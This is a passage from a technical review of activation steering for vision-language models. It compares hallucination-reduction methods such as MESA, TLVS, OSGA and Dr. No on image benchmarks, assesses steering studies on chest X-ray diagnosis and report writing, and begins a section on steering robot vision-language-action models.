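Nullu, a later method, removes directions associated with hallucination instead of adding one. It left caption length almost unchanged but made rare words more frequent and common words less frequent. The team regards this as a risk, because a more specific word is easier to get wrong. The shift could also distort the CHAIR score, because CHAIR counts only invented objects that are on a fixed list or are synonyms of those listed.

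The team blames the way these methods build their vectors. Masking or blurring an image at random makes hallucination more likely, but it also disturbs everything else about the output, so the difference in activations mixes the two:

$$d = \Delta_{\text{hallucination}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

They call such a vector entangled. The equation describes entanglement but doesn't prove that it occurs, because nobody can observe the two parts separately. The evidence for it comes from the changes in length and vocabulary.

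### Training the vector to leave other behaviour alone

The team's remedy, MESA, replaces random damage with a learned change to the visual tokens. They first run the model on the original image and on several damaged versions (noisy, masked, blurred or cut up and shuffled), as well as with no image at all. They record the probabilities for the first token of the answer each time. A small network then learns a change to the visual tokens that minimises

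$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k\, \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_k) + \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $P$ is the distribution with the learned change, $P_k$ the one with the $k$-th kind of damage, and $P_0$ the original. The first term pulls the output towards what the model would write with little information from the image, with larger weights $w_k$ for damage that changes the output more. The second term keeps the output close to the original but ignores the most likely tokens, where the team expects hallucinations to appear, so the two terms conflict less than they appear to in the formula.

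The steering vector for each layer is the main direction, across many examples, of the difference between the original activations and the altered ones (original minus altered). MESA adds these vectors at every generated token. The table shows the results on 1,000 images from MSCOCO, a collection of labelled photographs. All figures except length are percentages.

| Model and edit | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ | $\text{CHAIR}_I$ | Recall | Average length |
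|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL, none | 38.7 | 14.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-VL, VTI | 31.4 | 9.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL, Nullu | 34.2 | 10.3 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen-VL, MESA | 29.0 | 8.2 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

In LLaVA-1.5, VTI shortened captions by about a fifth. It cut $\text{CHAIR}_S$, the share of captions with at least one invented object, by 17%, but cut $\text{CHAIR}_I$, the share of object mentions that were invented, by only 10%. Longer captions have more chances to include an invented object, so the shortening probably explains some of the drop in $\text{CHAIR}_S$. It is a less convincing explanation in Qwen-VL, where $\text{CHAIR}_I$ fell by about a third. Cutting the unsteered captions to the same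 length and scoring them again would test this directly.

MESA did better on both CHAIR scores in both models, and its captions were only about 5% shorter in LLaVA-1.5 and slightly longer in Qwen-VL. The end-of-answer margin also stayed close to the unsteered model's, which is a pleasant surprise because the training uses only the first token of each answer and doesn't directly control where a caption ends. Both training terms mattered. In LLaVA-1.5, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ was 46.4% with only the first term and 41.6% with only the second. The steering strength needs care, because recall dropped sharply at 1.6. The team chose 1.4 after looking at CHAIR results, which may make MESA's scores look slightly better than they should.

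### Inventions traded for omissions

The trade-off is easier to see in POPE answers than in captions. The MESA study reports precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO questions about popular objects. The table below converts these into counts per 1,000 questions, half of which are about objects in the picture.

| Edit | Present, answer "yes" | Present, answer "no" (omission) | Absent, answer "yes" (invention) | Absent, answer "no" |
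|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 451 | 49 | 119 | 381 |
| VTI | 392 | 108 | 29 | 471 |
| Nullu | 424 | 76 | 63 | 437 |
| MESA | 426 | 74 | 50 | 450 |

VTI cut inventions from 119 to 29 but more than doubled omissions, from 49 to 108. The model's overall accuracy still rose from 83.2% to 86.4%, and its precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) from 79% to 93%. A reader who saw only accuracy and precision would miss the increase in omissions.

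Whether steering helped depends on how much harm each kind of error does. VTI removes 90 inventions and adds 59 omissions, so the unsteered model is preferable if an omission does more than about one and a half times as much harm as an invention. For MESA the threshold is a little under three times. Overlooking a pedestrian could easily be more than three times as bad as braking for one who isn't there. But most frames from a car's camera may contain no pedestrian, which gives a model many more chances to invent one than to miss one. An operator would have to redo the calculation with its own figures for the frequency and harm of each error, and it can do so only if the developer reports both kinds.

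### Steering where the output depends on the image

MESA applies the same strength at every generated token, although many words in a caption hardly depend on the picture. A different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, measured this dependence. They took an answer that the model had already written and computed, for each token $y_t$,

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{image, earlier text}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{earlier text})$$

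If "horse" has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.05 without it, $\Delta_t$ is the natural logarithm of 16, or about 2.8. If "a" is equally likely with or without the image, $\Delta_t$ is zero. In LLaVA-1.5, $\Delta_t$ was near zero for most tokens, but for the 5% that depended most on the image, its absolute value was at least 2.3, which means the image raised or lowered their probability by a factor of about ten or more.

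Most tokens in an answer carry little visual information, so averaging a vector over the whole answer dilutes the visual signal. If 5% of tokens carry a signal $v$ and the others contribute only noise, the average contains just $0.05v$. TLVS instead takes the average activation on the most image-dependent 5% of tokens and subtracts the average on the least dependent 5%. It then refines the vectors on answers in which people had corrected hallucinations.

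TLVS also varies the strength from token to token. At every step it runs the model with and without the image and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It standardises that difference to a number $s_t$, which is 0 for an average token and 1 for a token one standard deviation above average. The strength is then

$$\lambda_t = 1.5\,\sigma(s_t - 2.25)$$

$\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe. An average token gets a strength of 0.14, and a token three standard deviations above average gets 1.02. A separate cap can reduce the strength where the model is already confident.

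This rule may steer too weakly when models invent objects by following what is usual in text and ignoring the picture. Models often do this, and the two sets of probabilities would then barely differ. The measurements are fairly reassuring, since invented objects received stronger steering on average than real ones. But the TLVS paper attributes some remaining hallucinations partly to imperfect token selection.

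The best evidence for varying the steering strength comes from AMBER, a test that scores image descriptions for invented content and for coverage of what the image actually shows. All figures are percentages.

| Edit | LLaVA-1.5: answers with an invention | LLaVA-1.5: coverage | Qwen2.5-VL: answers with an invention | Qwen2.5-VL: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 50.3 | 29.0 | 51.6 |
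| Refined vectors, fixed strength | 28.1 | 44.5 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| TLVS, varying strength | 19.7 | 51.8 | 16.7 | 51.2 |

With a fixed strength, the refined vectors reduced inventions but also lowered coverage. Varying the strength reduced inventions further and restored nearly all the lost coverage, and in LLaVA-1.5 it raised coverage above its original level. The CHAIR results for LLaVA-1.5 were similar, with $\text{CHAIR}_S$ falling from 46.0% to 31.2% and recall rising from 78.9% to 82.2%. In Qwen2.5-VL, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ halved from 24.0% to 12.0%, but recall fell from 86.7% to 83.9%. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 85.1% to 89.8% in LLaVA-1.5 but only from 86.9% to 87.3% in Qwen2.5-VL, which had less room for improvement.

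TLVS needs two passes through the model for each token, which doubles the computation and raised the average time per caption from 3.3 to 6.8 seconds. The paper also warns that the method doesn't guarantee correctness and that people or external systems should still check outputs when the stakes are high.

It is safer to compare methods within a study than to rank them across studies, because results for the same method and model can differ. VTI slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy in the TLVS study but raised it in the MESA study. The unsteered model's $\text{CHAIR}_S$ also differed, at 46.0% in one study and 48.8% in the other.

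### A vector from a single example

TLVS and MESA both collect activations from many examples. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, asked whether one example is enough. Their method, OSGA, optimises a single vector once and uses it for all images, whereas Learn-to-Steer predicts a new vector for every input.

OSGA looks for an image on which the model is inconsistent. It generates several captions for each candidate, scores them with CHAIR and picks the image whose scores vary most. In the chosen example, one caption correctly describes giraffes on a hillside, and another adds an ostrich. Gradient descent then adjusts a vector $v$ to make the good caption $y^{+}$ more likely and the bad caption $y^{-}$ less likely:

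$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_k \log P_v(y^{+}_k) - \sum_k \log\big(1 - P_v(y^{-}_k)\big) + \gamma\, \text{dist}(v, E)$$

The last term keeps $v$ near an anchor $E$, and $\gamma$ sets how tightly. To compute $E$, OSGA uses an image generator to draw a picture from the VLM's own caption. It then subtracts that picture's visual tokens from those of the original image, so that $E$ reflects what the caption got wrong. At run time, OSGA adds $v$ to all the visual tokens at a chosen layer.

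In LLaVA-1.5, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 53.0% to 28.8% and $\text{CHAIR}_I$ from 14.0% to 7.7%, while recall fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Average POPE accuracy on MSCOCO images rose from 79.8% to 86.3%. These are large gains for one example. The procedure is only partly self-supervised, despite the team's description, because scoring captions with CHAIR requires images with labelled objects. Using CHAIR to choose the example may also favour the method when it is tested on CHAIR.

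The choice of example shows again why one error rate isn't enough. When the team repeated the optimisation with ten randomly chosen examples, the vectors gave an average $\text{CHAIR}_S$ of 24.6%, slightly better than the 25.8% from the selected example in the same comparison. But average recall was 67.4% with the random examples, compared with 77.6% with the selected one, so the descriptions left out far more of what was in the picture.

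The effect also depended on the layer and strength of steering. At strengths above 1, steering in layers 1 to 5 greatly reduced hallucination, but steering in layers 10 to 22 made it worse.

### Finding features for abstention

Reducing invented content doesn't help much when the image doesn't support any answer to the question. If someone asks what colour the cyclist's helmet is and the image shows no cyclist, any colour is wrong. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to steer LLaVA-1.6 to abstain in such cases, using the sparse autoencoders that Rajaram and colleagues trained.

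The researchers built 25,000 multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" among the options. Of these, 5,000 were answerable. The other 20,000 were split equally among four types: questions paired with the wrong image, questions about an absent object, questions containing a false assumption, and questions whose options left out the correct answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the unsteered model handled correctly, so that the features would reflect what it does when it abstains or answers.

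Each feature's score is its average value when the model abstained minus its average when the model answered. Features with large positive scores count as abstention features, and those with large negative scores count as commitment features. At layer 24, the strongest abstention feature averaged 19.9 when the model abstained and 4.5 when it answered, and it separated abstentions from answers almost perfectly.

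Dr. No uses the top three features of each kind. It adds the abstention directions and subtracts the commitment directions at every token of the prompt, before the answer begins:

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{abstain}} - v_{\text{commit}}), \qquad g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right)$$

The gate $g$ depends on $u$, the average value of the abstention features for this prompt. The threshold $\tau$ is halfway between the averages for the two groups, and $T$ is a quarter of the gap between them. If those averages are 20 and 4, then $\tau$ is 12 and $T$ is 4. A prompt with $u$ = 20 gets 88% of the full strength, while one with $u$ = 4 gets 12%. The edit added about 1% to the running time.

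### Unsupported questions declined, and correct answers lost

The main test was UNK-VQA, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that can't be answered from the image. The table includes two simpler methods. One asks the model whether its own answer is correct and discards doubtful answers, and the other adds a fixed number to the score of the "Unanswerable" option.

| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
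|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Discarding doubtful answers | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Adding 2 to the "Unanswerable" score | 29.4% | 53.8% |
| Dr. No, strength 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% |
| Dr. No, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% |

At the team's chosen strength of 5, Dr. No declined 17 more of every 100 unanswerable questions but gave 6 fewer correct answers per 100 answerable ones. It still answered half of the questions it should have declined. The instruction to abstain led the model to decline nearly all unanswerable questions but made it almost useless for ordinary ones.

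The team combines the two columns with a harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low. By this measure Dr. No scored 38.7%, compared with 35.2% without steering and 35.6% with randomly chosen features, so the choice of features matters. UNK-VQA may not require internal features at all, because Dr. No at strength 7 is almost identical to adding 2 to one option's score, and ordinary steering without a sparse autoencoder reached 38.2%. The features may partly encode the decision to pick "Unanswerable" rather than a judgement about the evidence.

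Hasanov and colleagues tried to rule this out by rewording the option. The improvement was similar with "No listed answer is supported by the image". For "The image does not provide enough information", the paper lists a rise from 34.8% to 38.4%, but the accuracies beside those figures imply a fall from 38.4% to 36.4%.

MM-UPD is a stricter test because each question comes in a solvable and an unsolvable version, and the model must handle both correctly to score. Averaged over the test's three parts, Dr. No raised the score from 38.4% to 44.4%. Here it clearly beat adding to the option's score, but a plain instruction to abstain reached 46.8%, and discarding low-probability answers reached 48.1%. Combining Dr. No with the instruction scored 49.2%, but the test is too small to establish that this is better than 48.1%.

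The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. When the question didn't fit the image, Dr. No scored 57.6%, higher than any other method. When the question was sensible but the correct answer was missing from the options, it scored 30.2%, while discarding low-probability answers scored 41.3%. A technician who uses a model to match a photograph of a damaged part to a list of known faults would face the second situation whenever the fault was not on the list, and would do better by discarding low-probability answers.

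## What has steering achieved on medical images?

A model that wrongly reports pneumonia in a child may cause needless treatment, and one that misses pneumonia may delay treatment the child needs. The main steering experiments use chest X-rays, because large public archives pair them with diagnostic labels or radiologists' reports.

### One question about 624 X-rays

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could help a VLM decide if a patient has pneumonia. The study used three chest X-ray models, MedGemma (4 billion weights), NV-Reason (3 billion) and CheXOne (3 billion), without changing their weights. The test set contained 624 X-rays of children, 390 labelled as pneumonia and 234 as normal.

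The team compared the models' scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word instead of reading their written answers. The team then turned the scores into a single number for each image and counted a number above a threshold as a diagnosis of pneumonia.

Each model had three steering vectors, each computed as the difference between two averages. The disease-text vector came from 30 statements that pneumonia was present and 30 that it was absent. The disease-image vector came from 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 normal ones, all paired with the same question. The yes-versus-no vector came from affirmative and negative phrasing, and controlled for a general tendency to answer "yes".

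None of the choices used the test images. The team set aside 100 other X-rays for choosing among 45 combinations of layer and strength, and another 100 for choosing the threshold. Both choices aimed for the highest F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of pneumonia cases caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of cases missed. The formula does not count normal X-rays correctly identified as normal.

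### Gains that a new threshold can match

The table shows F1 on the test set. The first row uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the others use a threshold chosen separately for each model and vector.

| Model and threshold | Unsteered | Disease text | Disease images | Yes versus no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, fixed | 0.576 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| MedGemma, calibrated | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
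| NV-Reason, calibrated | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.798 |
| CheXOne, calibrated | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.807 |

Calibrating the threshold raised the unsteered MedGemma's score to 0.891, and no steered version was reliably better than that. Steering seemed to improve the model greatly at the fixed threshold, but the yes-versus-no vector did slightly better there than either disease vector, which is hard to explain if the model had become better at recognising pneumonia.

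For example, suppose two normal X-rays score 0.1 and 0.2, and two with pneumonia score 0.3 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 misses both pneumonia cases. If steering adds 0.25 to every score, the ranking doesn't change, but the pneumonia cases rise to 0.55 and 0.65 while the normal ones stay below 0.5, so F1 rises from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 instead of steering would have the same effect, because the original scores already rank both pneumonia cases above the normal ones.

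Farina and colleagues therefore describe steering as control of the operating point, the balance between sensitivity (the share of pneumonia cases a system catches) and specificity (the share of normal images it clears). Hospitals need this control because a screening clinic and an intensive care unit may want different balances. For a yes-or-no question, though, moving the threshold is simpler. It requires some labelled images but no access to activations, and it cannot garble the model's text.

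### The model that did improve

NV-Reason is the exception, because both disease vectors raised its calibrated F1. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains are 0.039 to 0.119 for the text vector and 0.063 to 0.124 for the image vector, so both exclude zero. Both vectors also did clearly better than the yes-versus-no vector.

The starting point was very low, however. The unsteered model's F1 was 0.769, the same score a program would get by calling all 624 X-rays pneumonia, which would catch all 390 cases and raise 234 false alarms. At its calibrated threshold, the model was therefore probably not separating pneumonia from normal X-rays at all. With the disease-image vector, it caught 377 of the 390 cases but still flagged 97 of the 234 normal X-rays, a specificity of 0.585. The disease-text vector gave a specificity of 0.607.

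Those false alarms would matter more in a clinic than in this test set, where nearly two-thirds of the children have pneumonia. If 5% of patients had pneumonia, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about one in nine flagged patients would have it. With a calibrated threshold, unsteered MedGemma has a higher F1 than any steered version of NV-Reason.

Part of NV-Reason's gain may come from the answer format. The test compared "Yes" and "No" as the next word, but before steering the model gave both almost no probability. The disease-image vector raised their combined probability to about 25%. The team concedes that a better prompt might have had some of the same effect, and does not present the result as a standalone improvement in diagnosis.

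### What random vectors did

To test how much the effect depended on the vector's direction, Farina and colleagues also steered with 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength. Some of these produced large F1 gains at the fixed threshold. In CheXOne, the effects of all three chosen vectors fell within or near the range of the random ones, so the word "pneumonia" in a vector's name is little evidence of what the vector does.

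MedGemma's disease-text vector clearly beat the random vectors, but the model's calibrated F1 was slightly lower with the vector than without steering. A vector can therefore have a specific effect on a model's scores without making its diagnoses more accurate. The comparison with random vectors used only the fixed threshold, so it is unknown how often a random vector followed by calibration would also have raised NV-Reason's F1 above 0.769.

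The study used one public dataset with no information about age, sex or scanner, and the models may have seen some of the images in training. It is still the most careful test of steering for diagnosis described here, mainly because it compares each steered model with an unsteered model whose threshold was tuned in the same way.

### Choosing features by the errors they cause

Steering could be more useful for written reports, because they have no single threshold to move. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to edit the chest X-ray reports of three models: RadVLM (8 billion weights), LLaVA-Rad (7 billion) and CheXOne (3 billion). CheXOne is the same model as in the pneumonia study.

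They selected features by their effect on errors instead of by what the features seemed to mean. To count errors they used GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's own. It counts the findings that match, $M$, and the clinically significant errors, $E$, such as false findings, missed findings, and findings with the wrong location or severity. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + E}$$

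At each of four layers, the team kept the roughly 500 features whose average activity differed most between the reports with the most errors and those with the fewest. They then set one feature at a time to zero, had the model rewrite its reports on 100 validation X-rays, and counted how each type of error changed. They listed a feature for suppression if zeroing it reduced errors, and for boosting if zeroing it increased them. While the steered model writes, the method sets the suppressed features to zero, doubles the boosted ones, and adds only the resulting difference to the activation.

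The lists have to be separate for each error type because removing a feature can reduce one type of error while increasing another. When the feature that responds most strongly to text about old rib fractures and implanted devices was removed, RadVLM missed 0.37 more findings per report but made 0.08 fewer location errors. For 80 of the 500 features at the same layer, zeroing that feature alone reduced false findings but increased missed ones. The model evidently has no single "hallucination" direction that an engineer could suppress.

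The smaller effects are less certain. A feature for the stock ending "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia." was chosen for suppression because zeroing it cut location errors by 0.09 per report, or nine errors in 100 reports. When hundreds of features are tested on so few reports and those with the largest effects are selected, some will be selected by luck.

The team fixed the settings on validation data and tested each model once, on 3,314 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR archive. Their composite score weights GREEN at 40% and divides the other 60% among three other automatic measures of agreement with the radiologist's report.

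| Model | Composite, unsteered | Composite, steered | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 31.5 | 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 33.3 | 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 25.0 | 29.2 | 17.0% |

GREEN itself rose by between 1.0 and 2.9 points in the three models, and all three gains were statistically significant. The 17.0% gain for CheXOne looks too high. Applying the stated weights to its four published scores gives 26.6 for the unsteered model, not 25.0, which would make the gain about 10%. The main results also don't compare the selected features with randomly chosen ones, so they don't show how much the causal screening contributed.

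Steering is attractive partly because it needs less computation than reinforcement learning. For RadVLM, building the autoencoders and screening the features took about 27 GPU-hours, compared with about 350 to train a version of the model with reinforcement learning. According to the paper, though, reinforcement learning improves reports more.

### More complete reports, with more false findings

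Steering reduced some kinds of error but increased others, which the composite score does not show. The table gives the number of significant errors in RadVLM's reports on MIMIC-CXR and on 3,307 X-rays from a second archive, IU-Xray, where the team reused the same features and settings.

| Error | MIMIC-CXR, unsteered | MIMIC-CXR, steered | IU-Xray, unsteered | IU-Xray, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
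| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | 2,140 | 2,363 |
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | 6,498 | 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | 203 | 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | 310 | 245 |
| All errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 | 9,565 | 8,852 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the steered model made more errors in total, and false findings rose by 21%. GREEN still improved because recovering a missed finding turns an error into a match, and the score is the number of matches divided by matches plus errors. For example, a report with two matching findings and four errors scores 2/6, or 0.33. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the report has three matches and five errors, and its score rises to 3/8, or 0.375.

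This is the opposite of what VTI did on everyday photographs, where steering reduced inventions but increased omissions. Whether the trade is worthwhile again depends on how much harm each error does. Steering RadVLM added 1,112 false findings and prevented 654 missed ones, so, ignoring other errors, it is worthwhile only if a missed finding does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a false one. That is plausible for a collapsed lung and less so for a minor scar, but the counts don't distinguish between them.

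Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that many of the extra false findings are stock phrases that come with fuller reports rather than dangerous inventions. In one of their published examples, steering added a mention of a dialysis catheter that the original report had left out. In another, it added false findings of fluid around the lung and a partly collapsed lung to a report that had been correct.

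The results on IU-Xray are more encouraging. Total errors fell by 713 and the composite rose by 5.4%, but one of the composite's components, which checks 14 standard chest labels, fell from 49.2 to 47.0. The features evidently don't depend on one archive's writing style, although the transfer was tested with only one of the three models.

They also tested whether different models share features. Autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so features can't be matched by number. Instead, they compared which error types each model's top features mainly affected. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, pairs of models scored 0.65 to 0.75 for helpful features and 0.41 to 0.58 for error-linked features. They conclude that each model needs its own list of features to suppress. This is sensible advice, but the measure is coarse because it covers only four error types, so two sets of features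 could have the same profile while responding to entirely different things.

Selecting features by their descriptions has worked less well. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on MAIRA-2, a report-writing model from Microsoft, and had a language model describe its 16,384 features. Only 288 of the descriptions accurately predicted when a feature would be active. The team then steered with some of these features, one at a time, on 7,906 X-ray studies. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way with no other change. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. Steering with a feature described as "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" led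 the model to add a mention of a collapsed lung to one report.

### Invented comparisons with earlier scans

Radiologists often compare a scan with the patient's previous one, and over 76% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR's training data mention an earlier examination. Models learn this pattern and write "no interval change" even when given only one image. An incorrect comparison could delay treatment by calling a condition stable, or lead to an unnecessary procedure by calling it worse.

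One remedy is to retrain a model on reports with the comparisons removed, but the model then can't make comparisons when earlier scans are available. With steering, an operator can switch the suppression off in those cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, used reports with and without comparisons to build a vector for suppressing them.

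To avoid entangling the vector with medical content, the team used a language model to sort the findings into categories such as improved, worsened and unchanged. They found the main direction of difference in each category, made these directions perpendicular to one another with QR decomposition, and averaged them. During report writing, they subtracted the averaged vector from the outputs of the attention steps and rescaled the activations to their original length.

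The team describes the final vector as free of clinical meaning, but the mathematics does not ensure this, so the case for the method has to come from experiments. QR makes the category directions perpendicular to each other, not to clinical findings, and it removes from later directions part of what they share with earlier ones. Suppose two directions are proportional to (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first coordinate is the shared tendency to compare and the others are medical content. The QR average has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the shared direction, compared with 0.82 for a plain average.

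Those experiments gave mixed results. In BiomedGPT, the main test model, steering lowered an automatic detector's score for invented comparisons from 0.237 to 0.189 on MIMIC-CXR, and the number of sentences containing them from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. Random and shuffled vectors had no such effect. In a smaller model, the same method raised the detector's score from 0.270 to 0.290, though a vector built from 50 hand-picked report pairs lowered it to 0.222.

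Steering had no effect on LLaVA-Med, but the unsteered model scored only 0.05 on the detector, so it had few comparisons to remove. Li and colleagues suggest that steering works poorly in models that place visual tokens before the text. That would be an important limit because most VLMs in steering research have that design. However, steering did change the reports of RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad, which also use visual tokens.

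BiomedGPT's score for clinical findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321, which would be remarkable if the cause was an edit aimed at phrasing. However, one variant listed with a steering strength of zero also raised the clinical score, to 0.295, while leaving both comparison measures unchanged. Until someone explains that result, it is unsafe to credit the rise to the steering vector.

The vector from MIMIC-CXR also reduced the detector's score on two other archives, by 31% and 37%. These figures use the best settings for each archive, which differed. The edit to the attention outputs that worked best on MIMIC-CXR reduced the score on IU-Xray by only 5%.

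The published reports also show that steering can remove a correct finding along with an unsupported comparison. In one case, the unsteered model wrote that fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) had progressed. The radiologist's report confirms the oedema, so only the claim about progression was unsupported. The steered report left out the oedema altogether, yet its clinical score rose slightly. Both versions missed free air in the abdomen, which had prompted the radiologist to page a colleague.

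Steering MAIRA-2 with a feature for "Describing findings without comparison to prior images" changed one report's description of the heart's outline from "unchanged" to "unremarkable". An automatic judge gave this edit full marks and found no side effects. But the edit could have introduced an error, because "unremarkable" means that nothing is wrong, and a heart can be both unchanged and enlarged.

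### Does the answer depend on the image?

None of these scores directly measures whether a model uses the X-ray. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a larger, unsteered version of MedGemma with 27 billion weights. The model answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 X-rays, then answered them again with the X-ray replaced by one from another examination, usually of the same patient.

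Only 4.26% of answers changed with the image when the prompt also included the original radiology report, compared with 20.94% without the report. An unchanged answer may be correct, since both X-rays may show the same finding. But in a version of the test that included the report and used a slightly different prompt, answers changed no more often when the two examinations had different labels for the finding (4.3%) than when they had the same label (4.8%).

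Swapping the X-ray in the same way would be a useful check on a steered model. If steering makes reports more complete by encouraging stock phrases, the added sentences should stay the same when the X-ray changes, but if it helps the model use the image, they should change too. The steering studies did not include this test.

### Tests with doctors and patients

Radiologists did not judge the results in the pneumonia study or in any of the three studies of steered reports. A limited search of preprints found no other steering study in which they did. Li and colleagues call for research on how steered reports affect radiologists' work and confidence.

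Such tests are feasible, because other teams have run them on unsteered models. For *MRI2Rep* (2026), a system that writes reports on liver scans, two radiologists graded 100 reports without knowing which 40 came from the model. They accepted 75% and 70% of the model's reports, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), the paper behind NV-Reason, describes a smaller test. Two radiologists read ten X-rays without help, then with a list of abnormalities from the model, and finally with its full reasoning. The team recorded how long the radiologists took and let them revise their reports at each stage.

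Adding a steered version to either design would show whether doctors notice when steering adds false findings or leaves out real ones. The archive tests can't show this, even when they cover X-rays from more than one hospital. None of the steering studies followed a model in use at a hospital or measured patient outcomes.

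## Can steering control robots and vehicles?

A robot carries out its model's output at once, so a bad steering edit can cause a wrong movement before anyone notices, whereas a doctor can read a model's draft report before acting on it. These robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers usually make by training a VLM further on recordings of robots at work.

### From an instruction to a movement

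Suppose a robot arm receives the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". The VLA takes in the instruction, camera images and, in many models, the current positions of the arm's joints. It outputs numbers that set how far the arm moves and turns the gripper, and whether the gripper opens or closes.

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, generates actions much as a VLM generates words. Its developers turned a set of rarely used tokens into action tokens, each of which stands for a small range of movement. This makes the model sensitive to small disturbances, because the arm gets a different command whenever a different token scores highest. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that replacing the activations at any layer except the last with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions made OpenVLA fail every task.

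π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a second network called an action expert. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, put the expert at 300 million weights and the VLM it draws on at about 3 billion. The expert attends to the VLM's activations and produces a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, by a method known as flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

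$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The expert learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. For example, if the noise is −1 and the recorded movement is 3, the halfway point is 1 and the correct prediction there is 4. At run time, the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in small steps until it has a usable chunk of actions. An engineer can steer the VLM, the expert or both.

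### When each action changes the next picture

When a robot moves, its cameras capture new images, which the model uses to choose the next action. Engineers call this closed-loop control. Answering a question about a photograph involves no such loop, because a wrong answer doesn't change the photograph. The loop lets a robot correct itself. If a gripper stops a centimetre short of a bowl, the new images show the gap and the model can move the gripper closer. But a mistake can also take the arm to a position that no training recording covers, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

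Small errors can build up over many steps. If an edit gave each step a 1% chance of a mistake the robot couldn't recover from, a 200-step task would succeed only about 13% of the time. An edit that pushed the gripper one millimetre too far at each step would put it 10 centimetres off after 100 steps, unless the model corrected for it.

An edit can also look accurate on recorded data and still ruin a task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a sparse autoencoder that averaged over π0.5's 50 action tokens captured more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but success on simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Researchers have to let a robot carry out the steered actions to find out whether steering works on it.

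### Fast, slow, high and low

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, present the first framework for steering VLAs through their internal representations. They looked for words inside the feed-forward step of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, w_i$$

The team calls the vectors $w_i$ value vectors. They are fixed after training, but the activity $m_i(x)$ of unit $i$ depends on the input. Each $w_i$ has as many entries as the vectors that the model converts into token scores, so the team could convert $w_i$ the same way and see which tokens scored highest. For one value vector in π0, a predecessor of π0.5, the top tokens included "tough", "strength" and "toughest".

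Randomly sampled value vectors had recognisable themes about as often in π0 as in PaliGemma, the VLM it is based on. Training on robot actions evidently preserved much of the vocabulary's structure, even though a VLA does not need to output text.

To steer, the team chose a cluster $S$ of units with a common theme and fixed their activity:

$$m_i(x) \rightarrow c \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

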